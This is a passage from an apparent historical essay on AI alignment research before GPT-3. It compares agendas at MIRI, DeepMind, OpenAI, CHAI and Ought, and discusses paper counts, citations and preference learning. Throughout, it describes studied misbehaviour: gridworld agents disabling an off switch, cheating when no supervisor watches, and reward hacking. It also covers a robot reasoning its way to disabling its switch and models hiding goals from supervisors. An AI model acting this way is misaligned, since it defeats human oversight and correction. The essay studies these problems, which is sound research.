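Paper counts from the last two years before GPT-3 are particularly unfair to MIRI. Apart from blog posts, MIRI's only 2020 items in the database were papers its researchers had first released several years earlier. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once the paper was formally published, so "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, counts as 2020 research even though it had been available since at least 2017. Anyone using the database to measure agent foundations in 2020 would therefore count MIRI's old research and almost none of its new research.

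We can gauge how much this matters by estimating how many papers MIRI might have published under a different policy. Larks's figures for 2019 give about 0.45 results per researcher. At that rate, MIRI's 20 researchers would have added 9 papers to the 82 in the database for 2020, or 10% of the new total. Dividing the database's 92 papers for 2019 by Larks's 110 researchers instead gives a rate of about 0.84. MIRI would then have added 17 papers, or 17% of the new total.

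These estimates assume that MIRI's researchers would have written papers as often as everyone else. Theorists might write fewer, since a hard problem can take years. Some of the 20 were also engineers on other projects, so not all of the missing papers would have been on agent foundations. The estimates leave out theorists at other institutions, whose papers the database could already include. Even so, MIRI would have to have kept several times as much research secret as these estimates suggest for agent foundations to make up most of the field's output in 2020.

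Counting only formal papers and leaving out blog posts probably also understates both prosaic alignment and agent foundations, and overstates the ML-based safety research that people write up for conferences. MIRI's researchers presented their work on agents that are part of their own world as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and Christiano's iterated amplification appeared there as a series too. Of the 358 web items in the database, 106 came from that forum, but Riedel and Deibel called their coverage of web content haphazard and left it out of most of their analysis.

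### What the research was about

Riedel and Deibel did not divide technical papers by approach, though they hoped to add finer categories later. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is more useful here because it covers blog posts as well as papers and groups the research by subject. Shah chose from about 500 articles, mostly from 2019, and linked to more than 300. The review opens with a summary of about 1,600 words, roughly a quarter of which covers forecasting, the general case for worrying about AI and similar subjects. The table divides the rest of the summary by approach.

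| Approach | Words in the summary | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising very capable systems and keeping them correctable | 450 | 39% |
| Learning what people value | 180 | 16% |
| Safe reinforcement learning and adversarial examples | 170 | 15% |
| Side effects, incentives and oracles | 160 | 14% |
| Agent foundations | 110 | 9% |
| Interpretability | 50 | 4% |
| Mesa-optimisation | 40 | 3% |

The largest category consists mainly of iterated amplification and debate. It also includes proposals to train a system to be corrigible, meaning that it tries to keep people in control and lets them correct it or shut it down. One proposal was to have a second AI system search for situations in which the original system would resist correction, and then train the original not to resist. All of this research aims to align systems built with existing training methods, so it is prosaic alignment in the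 strict sense. Counting mesa-optimisation, which is arguably prosaic too, would bring the total to 42%, somewhat more than the rough estimate of 30% for researchers in September 2018.

The agent foundations category covers attempts to define optimisation, the study of agents that are part of their world, and decision theory. Optimisation is harder to define than it sounds. If an optimiser is anything that increases some quantity, then a bottle cap is an optimiser, because it increases the amount of water kept in the bottle.

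Shah's choices affect these shares. The summary gives decision theory a single sentence, in which Shah admits to not having followed the subject closely. If decision theory had received as much space as side effects, agent foundations would make up 15% of the technical part. Some people would also classify the research on side effects, incentives and oracles (AI systems that only make predictions) as agent foundations, because much of it is theoretical. Adding that whole category and mesa-optimisation, but keeping decision theory at one sentence, would bring agent foundations to 27%.

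Shah's review also gives machine learning experiments less space than their numbers would justify. Shah concentrated on articles with a new conceptual insight, because there is little to write about a paper that mainly improves a score. In the full review, Shah describes practical methods for learning people's preferences in six short items, then notes that the area is very large, with many other recent papers. Interpretability and adversarial examples also get little attention, because Shah had not been following them. A review that gave each paper the same space would probably give more of its total space to ML-based safety research and less to prosaic alignment.

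Topics can also mislead readers about method. Larks's review for 2020 listed 23 pieces of research under FHI, one of the four largest technical contributors in the database. Most were on subjects like strategy, forecasting and politics. Larks tagged only one of the six technical pieces as agent foundations, two as reinforcement learning, two as amplification and one as value learning. Someone relying on the tags would conclude that FHI's technical research was mostly about machine learning.

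But five of the six were mathematical, and the other was a guide to Christiano's iterated amplification. One of those tagged as reinforcement learning proved that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy has to try everything, so it will sooner or later fall into any trap in its environment. The other reinforcement learning paper modified the idealised learner AIXI to defer to a mentor when unsure. One of the amplification papers proved theorems about when debate between AI systems favours the truth. The value learning paper proved that two desirable properties of a system that learns its goals as it goes along are nearly the same. The paper tagged as agent foundations used causal diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to manipulate people, and some of its authors were at DeepMind.

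FHI's place among the largest contributors is therefore poor evidence for the machine learning account. Six pieces from one institute cannot show how much of the research at CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI was similar.

On the mathematics account, theorists also chose the problems that machine learning researchers went on to study. In one example from Shah's review, MIRI published a strict definition of corrigibility in 2015. Shah guessed that MIRI wanted a simple change to the system's values that would make it accept correction, because a very intelligent system would find a simple rule hard to get around. The proposals to train corrigible systems keep the same aim but drop the demand for a simple rule. An outline of safety research topics by the Future of Life Institute also borrows heavily from MIRI's agent foundations agenda, as well as from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's machine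 learning agenda. The theorists thus influenced which problems other people thought needed solving, even when those people used quite different methods.

### What citations measure

Citation counts make machine learning look far more important than paper counts do. One example is Toner and Acharya (2022), *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and Acharya started from a map of science that groups papers into clusters based on their citations of each other. They searched it for terms such as "adversarial example", "interpretability" and "inverse reinforcement learning", then read titles and abstracts to remove clusters that were mostly about something else.

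| Topic | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 |

This is less than 1% of all AI research but many times the size of Riedel and Deibel's database. The growth came mostly in the second half of the 2010s, and robustness research began growing quickly around 2017. Agent foundations was not one of the three topics, so the study cannot show how it compares with machine learning.

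Most of these papers are adjacent ML research. Toner and Acharya knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because they worried about giving AI systems the wrong goals, but much of the research in those clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots respond better to their users. The most cited work was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations.

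Toner and Acharya also found a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, and judged about 41% of them relevant to safety. The cluster's most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. None of the four is a work of agent foundations, and the only technical paper, *Concrete Problems*, is about machine learning.

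*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written for machine learning researchers and covers topics close to robustness and reward learning, but the pattern of citations put it in this cluster with popular and philosophical books about the future of AI. This suggests that the literature on AI risk was still fairly separate from mainstream research on the same problems, though the method puts each paper in only one cluster, so it can't show how many links a paper has to the others.

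A paper's citation count depends heavily on how many people work in its subject. By the time of Toner and Acharya's study, a 2015 paper on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 citations. If each of the 110 researchers on Larks's list had written one paper citing MIRI's work on logical induction, it would have had 110 citations, less than 2% as many. A paper could be required reading for the whole AI risk field and still have far fewer citations than one that ordinary machine learning researchers cite in passing.

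When Riedel and Deibel ranked papers by citations, they warned that papers on the edge of the field, such as those on interpretability or driverless cars, can dominate the top of the list because they have wider audiences. Hendrycks's missing paper shows how much one borderline case can matter. Citations are therefore better evidence of which safety research reached other machine learning researchers than of what people in the AI risk field considered important. Riedel told the critic that judging a paper's importance to the field would require knowing how often other safety papers cited it, but the database records only total citations.

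## What MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI said they were working on

Before GPT-3, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published plans for aligning AGI built with existing methods. MIRI spent about a year studying AGI developed from machine learning, but its leaders thought such a system would be too opaque to align. CHAI used machine learning a great deal, though its central idea would apply to almost any kind of intelligent machine.

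Published agendas are weak evidence of what researchers worked on day to day, since organisations also write them to attract donors and recruits. But unlike headcounts and budgets, they can show what kind of AI the researchers were preparing for.

### MIRI's agent foundations agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) said developers would need to do three things: build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, specify goals worth pursuing, and make the agent help them correct their mistakes. Four of the agenda's six research topics are about reliability.

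Soares and Fallenstein explained why testing would not be enough using the example of a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by selecting and varying the best ones. The algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, but it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution, and a system cleverer than people might find much stranger ones.

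Developers would therefore need to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve, and why this system should solve it. Nobody could answer the second question until such systems existed, but theorists could start on the first. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the endings. The full tree is far too big to build, but programmers could use the idea to work out what their shortcuts should approximate.

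MIRI wanted something similar for general intelligence. In a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares said that even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not build a smarter-than-human system that could put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

The 2014 agenda made no assumption about whether AGI would be prosaic. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to raise, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They also omitted problems that already had active research communities, including program verification, which they considered absolutely crucial. Their list therefore covers only what they thought MIRI should add, not everything they thought the field needed.

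### An agenda shared across laboratories

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) was the nearest thing to a common agenda. It described five problems, using an imaginary office cleaning robot as an example. Three of its six co-authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

- **Side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
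- **Reward hacking:** The robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** The robot should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot can try out different ways of mopping, as long as it doesn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

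They discussed possible solutions in terms of existing algorithms. To prevent side effects, a programmer might subtract points whenever the robot's surroundings differ from how they were at the start. But then the robot would also resist changes that other people make, and might put a chair back every time someone moved it. The programmer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That solves the problem with the chair, but doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

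MIRI published its own machine learning agenda a month later. According to its *New paper* (2016), agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, because those probably need the most work and are the most likely to change how researchers see everything else. MIRI described *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as starting with the long-term problems that apply most to present systems, because those are the easiest to connect to existing research.

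Both principles are about the order in which to do research, and neither requires a view about how AGI will arrive. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation. Their paper is good evidence that safety research with machine learning had support at leading laboratories by 2016, but weaker evidence that those laboratories were pursuing prosaic alignment.

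### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI (2016) announced the new agenda in May, before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. It planned to investigate what to do if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time produced AGI. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of MIRI's research team, planned to spend most of their time on this for at least a year.

They concentrated on AI that carries out limited tasks rather than AI that tries to improve the world in general. Even a limited task can be hard to keep limited. In his Google talk, Soares used the example of an enchanted broom that gets one point if a cauldron is full and none if it is empty. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still slightly raise its expected score by fetching more water in case there is a leak. MIRI wanted to learn how to build a system that would stop once it had done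 well enough. Another of the eight problems was how to make a system stick to typical examples of what people want. For example, a machine that had learned about burritos from a hundred examples should not start making tiny ones because they are cheaper.

Much of MIRI's machine learning agenda overlaps with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI matched four of the paper's five problems, at least roughly, to problems in its agenda; the exception was safe exploration. Christiano co-wrote the paper and, along with Yudkowsky, had suggested many of the initial ideas for MIRI's agenda.

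MIRI set a more demanding standard. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted solutions that would still work on systems much more capable than any that existed. They ruled out methods that depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They also hoped for very strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

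These aims come close to prosaic alignment. But MIRI meant the agenda mainly for cases where advanced AI arrived fairly soon and came fairly directly from the techniques of the time, and it did not think those cases were promising. In *miri update and fundraising case*, MIRI said it was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed paradigms with a better theoretical basis than the machine learning of the time. This fits Bensinger's later statement that none of MIRI's major programmes had focused on prosaic alignment.

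The agenda did not last long as a major programme. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) still expected it to take about half of its research time, with Taylor in charge. In a talk MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Taylor called it plausible that AGI would share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed, partly because DeepMind's Go program had beaten top players without any great conceptual breakthrough. They therefore gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would share features with existing systems.

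In the same update, however, MIRI forecast only limited progress that year in the two areas that covered most of the machine learning agenda. It gave each a score of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for decision theory. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. By then, MIRI had hired four other full-time researchers. Critch later worked at CHAI.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) said that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems had turned out to be "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though it still considered them highly important. It also said that the researchers had moved to other projects on good terms, but not whether they left because the work was going badly or the work shrank because they left.

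Larks, who wrote the annual reviews, came to doubt that MIRI had ever changed direction very much. In *2018 ai safety literature review and charity*, Larks recalled thinking the announced move towards machine learning was a mistake, but found that most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations. MIRI's plan to spend half its time on machine learning is therefore a poor guide to what it did in 2016 and 2017.

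### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

In November 2018, Soares described a different programme in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions*. One of its main aims was to find an alternative to gradient descent, with new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of this work about three years earlier. MIRI continued its agent foundations research alongside the new programme.

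The new programme involved a lot of programming, mostly in Haskell, a language with close links to mathematical logic. But MIRI did not expect its algorithms to compete with machine learning on speed or ease of use. Soares wanted "deconfusion", which he explained as reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was a child who hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity and wonders about subtracting infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that eight equals zero. Mathematicians later developed clearer concepts of infinity, which made it possible to see the error.

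Soares feared that developers could use gradient descent to reach AGI while still confused about how to align it. He also thought that even great progress in making existing systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice. MIRI thus took prosaic AGI seriously as a danger but rejected prosaic alignment as a solution, even though it was hiring engineers and running experiments.

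### DeepMind

DeepMind's safety team had only three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (November 2017), which had eight authors, divided safety problems into two kinds. In specification problems, the agent's reward leaves out something its designers care about, such as not breaking a vase. In robustness problems, the reward is right but the agent has trouble with unfamiliar conditions or takes dangerous risks while it learns.

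The algorithms the team tested learned to get plenty of the visible reward but failed the specification problems. The team expected this because the algorithms weren't designed to handle a reward that leaves something out. A better learner would have the same difficulty unless it had another source of information about what people wanted.

In September 2018 the team published a broader scheme that divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Assurance means monitoring and controlling a system while it operates, for example by examining how it makes decisions or ensuring that people can interrupt it. The scheme can apply to a warehouse robot as easily as to AGI, so DeepMind could use it to organise its safety research without predicting how AGI would be developed.

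DeepMind's reward modelling agenda followed in November and was more specific. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They wanted to keep the kind of creativity that AlphaGo had shown in a famous move no human would have recommended, but they did not want an agent to get a high score by exploiting a bug in its simulator. Both are surprising ways to score well, so a rule against surprising behaviour would prevent the creativity too.

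They proposed training a model of the user's wishes from feedback, then using reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well according to that model. If the task is too complicated for the user to judge, other agents can help. For example, if a user wants a long computer program but cannot tell whether it works, one helper agent could test it and another could explain what each part does. Developers would first train these helper agents on simpler tasks that people could judge unaided.

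Reward modelling is one of the clearest cases of prosaic alignment, but it was only one of the DeepMind safety team's varied agendas. Krakovna's research on side effects, for example, would be useful whether or not AGI came from existing techniques.

### OpenAI and Ought

OpenAI's safety research under Amodei and Christiano had three main lines. In 2017 they and DeepMind researchers trained agents from people's choices between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. Work on amplification and debate followed in 2018. That year Christiano described his job at OpenAI as a mixture of writing code, running experiments and working out what abilities people would need to build aligned AI in five, ten or twenty years.

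He started from existing techniques mainly because of competition. In a sense, he said, competitive pressure was the only reason there was a problem, because otherwise people could take as long as they needed. Careful developers fall behind if alignment makes their systems too slow or weak, so a safety method has to work with the most effective techniques available. An elegant alternative to gradient descent would do little good if it was so much slower or weaker that nobody adopted it.

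Amplification begins with a weak AI and a person who can train it. Once the AI is useful, the person answers harder questions with the help of several copies of it, and the AI then learns to answer as well as the whole group did. Suppose the person always divides a question into ten parts and gives each to a copy. After one round of training, a single copy could do work that used to take ten simple steps. With ten of these copies, the person could then handle a question that needs a hundred steps, and after another round, a thousand.

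Each new version learns from a group that should be more capable than it is, so it always has a competent supervisor. By the end, the person does very little of the supervising and the copies do the rest. The plan fails if any round of training introduces bad goals, or if people cannot divide the important questions into parts.

Ought studied whether people can divide questions this way, and did much of this work with human participants instead of trained systems. This research was therefore closer to prosaic alignment than many machine learning experiments were, although it involved little machine learning at first. A count of machine learning safety projects could easily leave it out.

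### CHAI

Stuart Russell's programme began with his view that the standard way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it do whatever achieves it, is a mistake. In a passage Soares quoted in the Google talk, Russell warned that if the objective depends on only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. A driverless car told only to minimise the time to the airport would take every corner as fast as it could without crashing. Russell also expected any sufficiently capable system to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it succeed at its task.

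Stuart Russell proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn about it from what they do. Researchers at Berkeley worked out what this would mean for an off switch. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which it is. The robot can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or let the owner decide.

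- Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off has a value of 0.
- Letting the owner decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner will stop the plan if it is bad.

The robot does best by leaving the owner in control. If it were certain the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting. If it also thought the owner might switch it off by mistake, it would have a reason to disable the switch.

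Much of the work by CHAI's researchers used machine learning to study how systems could infer people's preferences. But the off-switch calculation and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning apply to any kind of robot and do not provide a way to train one. Amodei and colleagues discussed the Berkeley approach as a possible way to avoid side effects, but thought practical systems with a rich enough model were still a long way off.

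In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that human-level AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs, so he did not assume that AGI would be prosaic either. His programme could still help with prosaic AGI if he was wrong, so it is fairest to call it partly prosaic.

### Eleven proposals on the eve of GPT-3

By May 2020 there were enough proposals for aligning machine learning systems that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) could compare 11 of them. The paper is dated 29 May, one day after OpenAI released the paper describing GPT-3, so Hubinger compiled his list before the field could absorb the new model's results.

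| Starting point | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Amplification | Five versions, with different training goals and ways to check for dangerous behaviour |
| Reward modelling | A narrow version for limited tasks and a recursive version for harder ones |
| Debate | Debate combined with tools for inspecting the models |
| Reinforcement learning | Training agents where cooperation and honesty pay, then inspecting them |
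| Limited uses of AI | "Microscope AI", in which people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act, and "STEM AI", which works only on science and engineering |

Eight of the eleven proposals therefore built on amplification, reward modelling or debate, the approaches associated with Christiano, Leike and Irving. This count doesn't measure prosaic alignment's share of the field, because Hubinger included only proposals for building advanced AI directly with machine learning. He expressly left out attempts to find a fundamentally different approach to AI, such as the alternative to gradient descent that others at MIRI, his employer, were working on.

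Hubinger judged every proposal by four questions: whether people would be happy with a model that pursued the training objective, whether training would produce such a model, whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from AGI.

His analysis of the simplest form of amplification shows why the questions need separate answers. Amp(M) is a person answering questions with help from a model M, and training teaches M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data and computing power, M would approach the behaviour of an enormous tree of people consulting one another over repeated rounds of training. Imitating this tree might be a good objective if the people are sensible. But a model could appear to imitate it while hiding different goals, and a supervisor might not notice in time. Even if everyone in the tree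 were honest, it might also lack the flashes of insight that some problems require.

Hubinger thought imitating human language might be a competitive way to build systems for general decision-making, though probably not for fine motor control. He considered it still an open question whether powerful AI would need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The table below classifies the main agendas by how closely they fit prosaic alignment. "Yes" means the work meets the strict definition. "Partly" means the work could apply to prosaic AGI but did not depend on it, or the researchers expected to need new ideas.

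| Organisation | Year | Agenda | Prosaic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2014 | Agent foundations | No |
| Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Partly |
| MIRI | 2016 | Alignment for advanced machine learning systems | Partly |
| CHAI | From 2016 | Uncertainty about human preferences | Partly |
| OpenAI | 2017–2018 | Human feedback, amplification and debate | Yes |
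| DeepMind | 2018 | Specification, robustness and assurance | Partly |
| DeepMind | 2018 | Reward modelling | Yes |
| Ought | From 2018 | Dividing hard questions into parts | Yes |
| MIRI | 2018 | An alternative to gradient descent | No |
| Hubinger, at MIRI | 2020 | Comparison of eleven proposals | Yes |

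## Whether the machine learning work had language models in view

Before 2019, researchers who studied AI safety with machine learning ran almost all their experiments on agents that played games, controlled simulated robots or moved around small grids. The wrong-target account is right about those experiments but less fair to OpenAI. By 2018, OpenAI's safety researchers had built two of their main proposals around questions and answers, and by 2019 they were training a language model on human preferences. The training method came from earlier experiments with Atari games and simulated robots.

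### Why researchers expected agents trained by reinforcement

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. One algorithm that could master many games looked like a step towards general intelligence. AlphaGo followed a year later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cited both programs as recent successes for reinforcement learning, and noted that such successes had come in tasks with a well-specified reward.

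Language models offered nothing comparable for safety experiments in 2017, when GPT-2 did not yet exist. Developers made language models useful by training a large model on a lot of text and then adapting it to particular tasks. Most of the papers that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) credits for this approach date from 2018 and 2019.

RL also suited the existing arguments about risk. Bostrom and MIRI had worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal very competently. Programmers specify an RL agent's goal as a numerical reward, so a researcher could build a tiny agent with a slightly wrong goal and measure what happened.

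Several safety problems follow almost directly from maximising a reward. An agent has no reason to protect anything its reward leaves out or to let people switch it off, and if it learns by trial and error, it may make a dangerous mistake before it learns to avoid it. Much of the period's experimental work was on misspecified rewards, side effects, interruption and safe exploration.

### Learning from comparisons in Atari and simulated robotics

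Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write a good reward, such as scrambling an egg. They thought the difficulty of writing rewards had led to recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the agent learned by ordinary RL to get high scores. The person then compared new clips of the agent. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which made the method practical.

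| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, and as good as or better than training on the true reward on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
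| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Worked for much of each run, but changes of scenery confused the agent |

The last three tasks had no existing reward to compare with. Contractors usually took three to five seconds per comparison. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the US minimum wage and that computing cost $25.

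The method did not always work. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of the game Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training caused a more general problem. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. The network had learned only part of what makes for good play, and the agent maximised that part.

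A 2018 follow-up again used Atari games and added human demonstrations. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), it assumed that human play was always preferable to the agent's. The agents in both projects did not read or write text.

### Gridworlds and lava

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested eight safety problems in nine environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. The team trained two recent RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment, repeated this 20 times, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

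In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal along a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. It can prevent this by stepping on a button, but that requires a detour. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14 (both numbers are invented). Each step costs 1 point, the goal is worth 50, and an interrupted agent stands still until step 100. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30. The detour earns 36 points every time. The agent therefore maximises its score by disabling the off switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

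The table gives results for seven of the nine environments.

| Environment | Unsafe behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Disabling interruptions | A2C did this, but Rainbow did not |
| Pushable box | Taking a short route that leaves the box stuck | Both did this |
| Absent supervisor | Taking a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | Both did this |
| Boat race | Going back and forth over one scoring tile instead of completing laps | Both did this |
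| Tomato watering | Wearing a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Both did this |
| Lava lake | Failing to adapt when the shore moves by one square | Both behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava |
| Island | Stepping into water, which breaks the robot | Both learned to reach the goal, but stepped into the water more than 100 times |

Rainbow ignored the interruptions because of the way it learns, as theorists had predicted, but only after the team made a small change to its code.

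The team chose these problems with the safety of very powerful agents in mind, including AGI. It left out reward learning and scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) because they were harder to turn into gridworlds. Both were central to later research on language models. The choice of a simple test bed therefore affected which problems got attention, even among people who considered the others important.

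Max Harms and others at MIRI also helped develop the absent supervisor environment, which the paper compares to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. Their involvement supports the claim that theorists helped choose the problems machine learning researchers studied.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to make an agent safer when its reward leaves something out. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will drive over grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her reward does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into any lava it meets.

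Their proposal was to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The robot considers many possible true rewards and gives each one a probability:

probability of a candidate ∝ prior × e^(β × S) / Z

- S is how well the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in the training world would score under the candidate.
- β is how good Alice is at designing rewards.
- Z corrects for candidates that would give almost any behaviour a high score.

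Suppose three candidates differ only in how they score lava: −10, 0 or +10 points. Because the training world contains no lava, S and Z are the same for all three. If the candidates start out equally likely, they stay equally likely, and the robot learns that it can't infer the value of lava from Alice's reward. A robot that plans cautiously will then avoid lava. In simulated grids, this approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally.

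Language appears in the paper only as an analogy. People who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot similarly interprets Alice's reward by considering why she would have chosen it in the world in front of her.

This kind of research continued after GPT-2. *SafeLife 1.0* (December 2019) introduced more complex environments for measuring side effects. The agents trained in them were good at their tasks but tended to cause a lot of damage.

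Some people at the time noticed the emphasis on RL. In a discussion of Shah's review of research from 2018 and 2019, one participant was surprised that alignment researchers paid so little attention to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. The participant suggested persuading DeepMind and OpenAI to move resources away from deep RL. Another replied that labelling everything people care about would usually cost too much.

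### Debate and amplification

Debate and iterated amplification do not fit the wrong-target account well. Both are built around answering questions, and neither requires an agent that moves around a world. A system needs language, or something equally expressive, to argue about important questions or help divide them into parts. Six of the eleven proposals Hubinger compared in May 2020 were versions of these two ideas.

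The first experiments on debate and amplification, however, used no natural language. The 2018 debate paper tested the idea with images of handwritten digits, and the amplification paper used simple algorithmic puzzles. Someone surveying the experiments would therefore count both papers as unrelated to language, although the proposals would eventually need it.

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all require people and machines to communicate, and that people communicate complex ideas in natural language. They did not think language models were ready for such communication in general, but pointed to one early result in which debaters that quoted from a text helped a system answer questions about it.

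This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety researchers were thinking about language models before GPT-3, but weaker evidence that they expected a language model to become AGI. Someone could think people will need language to supervise advanced AI and still expect the AI to be an RL agent that has learned to talk.

### From video clips to text

Three of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper (Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown) had also worked on the 2017 preference paper. The group applied much the same method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model learned to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

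The method has three steps.

1. People compare outputs. In 2017 they chose between two clips. In 2019 they chose the best of four pieces of text, because reading the original passage took time and they might as well judge several responses to it.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices. It was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a score instead of a word.
3. RL trains the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

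The second step uses almost the same formula for clips and for text. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. With four options, the formula's denominator has four terms instead of two. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The formula is the same whether A is a video of a robot or a summary of a news story.

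The third step needed one important change. An Atari agent starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and training could ruin that. Without a safeguard, the model wrote things like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

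Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries, β was 0.1. If training had made a summary 20 times as likely, the penalty would be 0.1 × log(20), or about 0.3 points.

With 5,000 comparisons, the method worked well for style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for description. For positive sentiment, they also preferred its continuations to those of a model trained with an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time, so human feedback worked better than the ready-made reward.

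Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles. People still preferred its summaries to ones written by humans 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even more.

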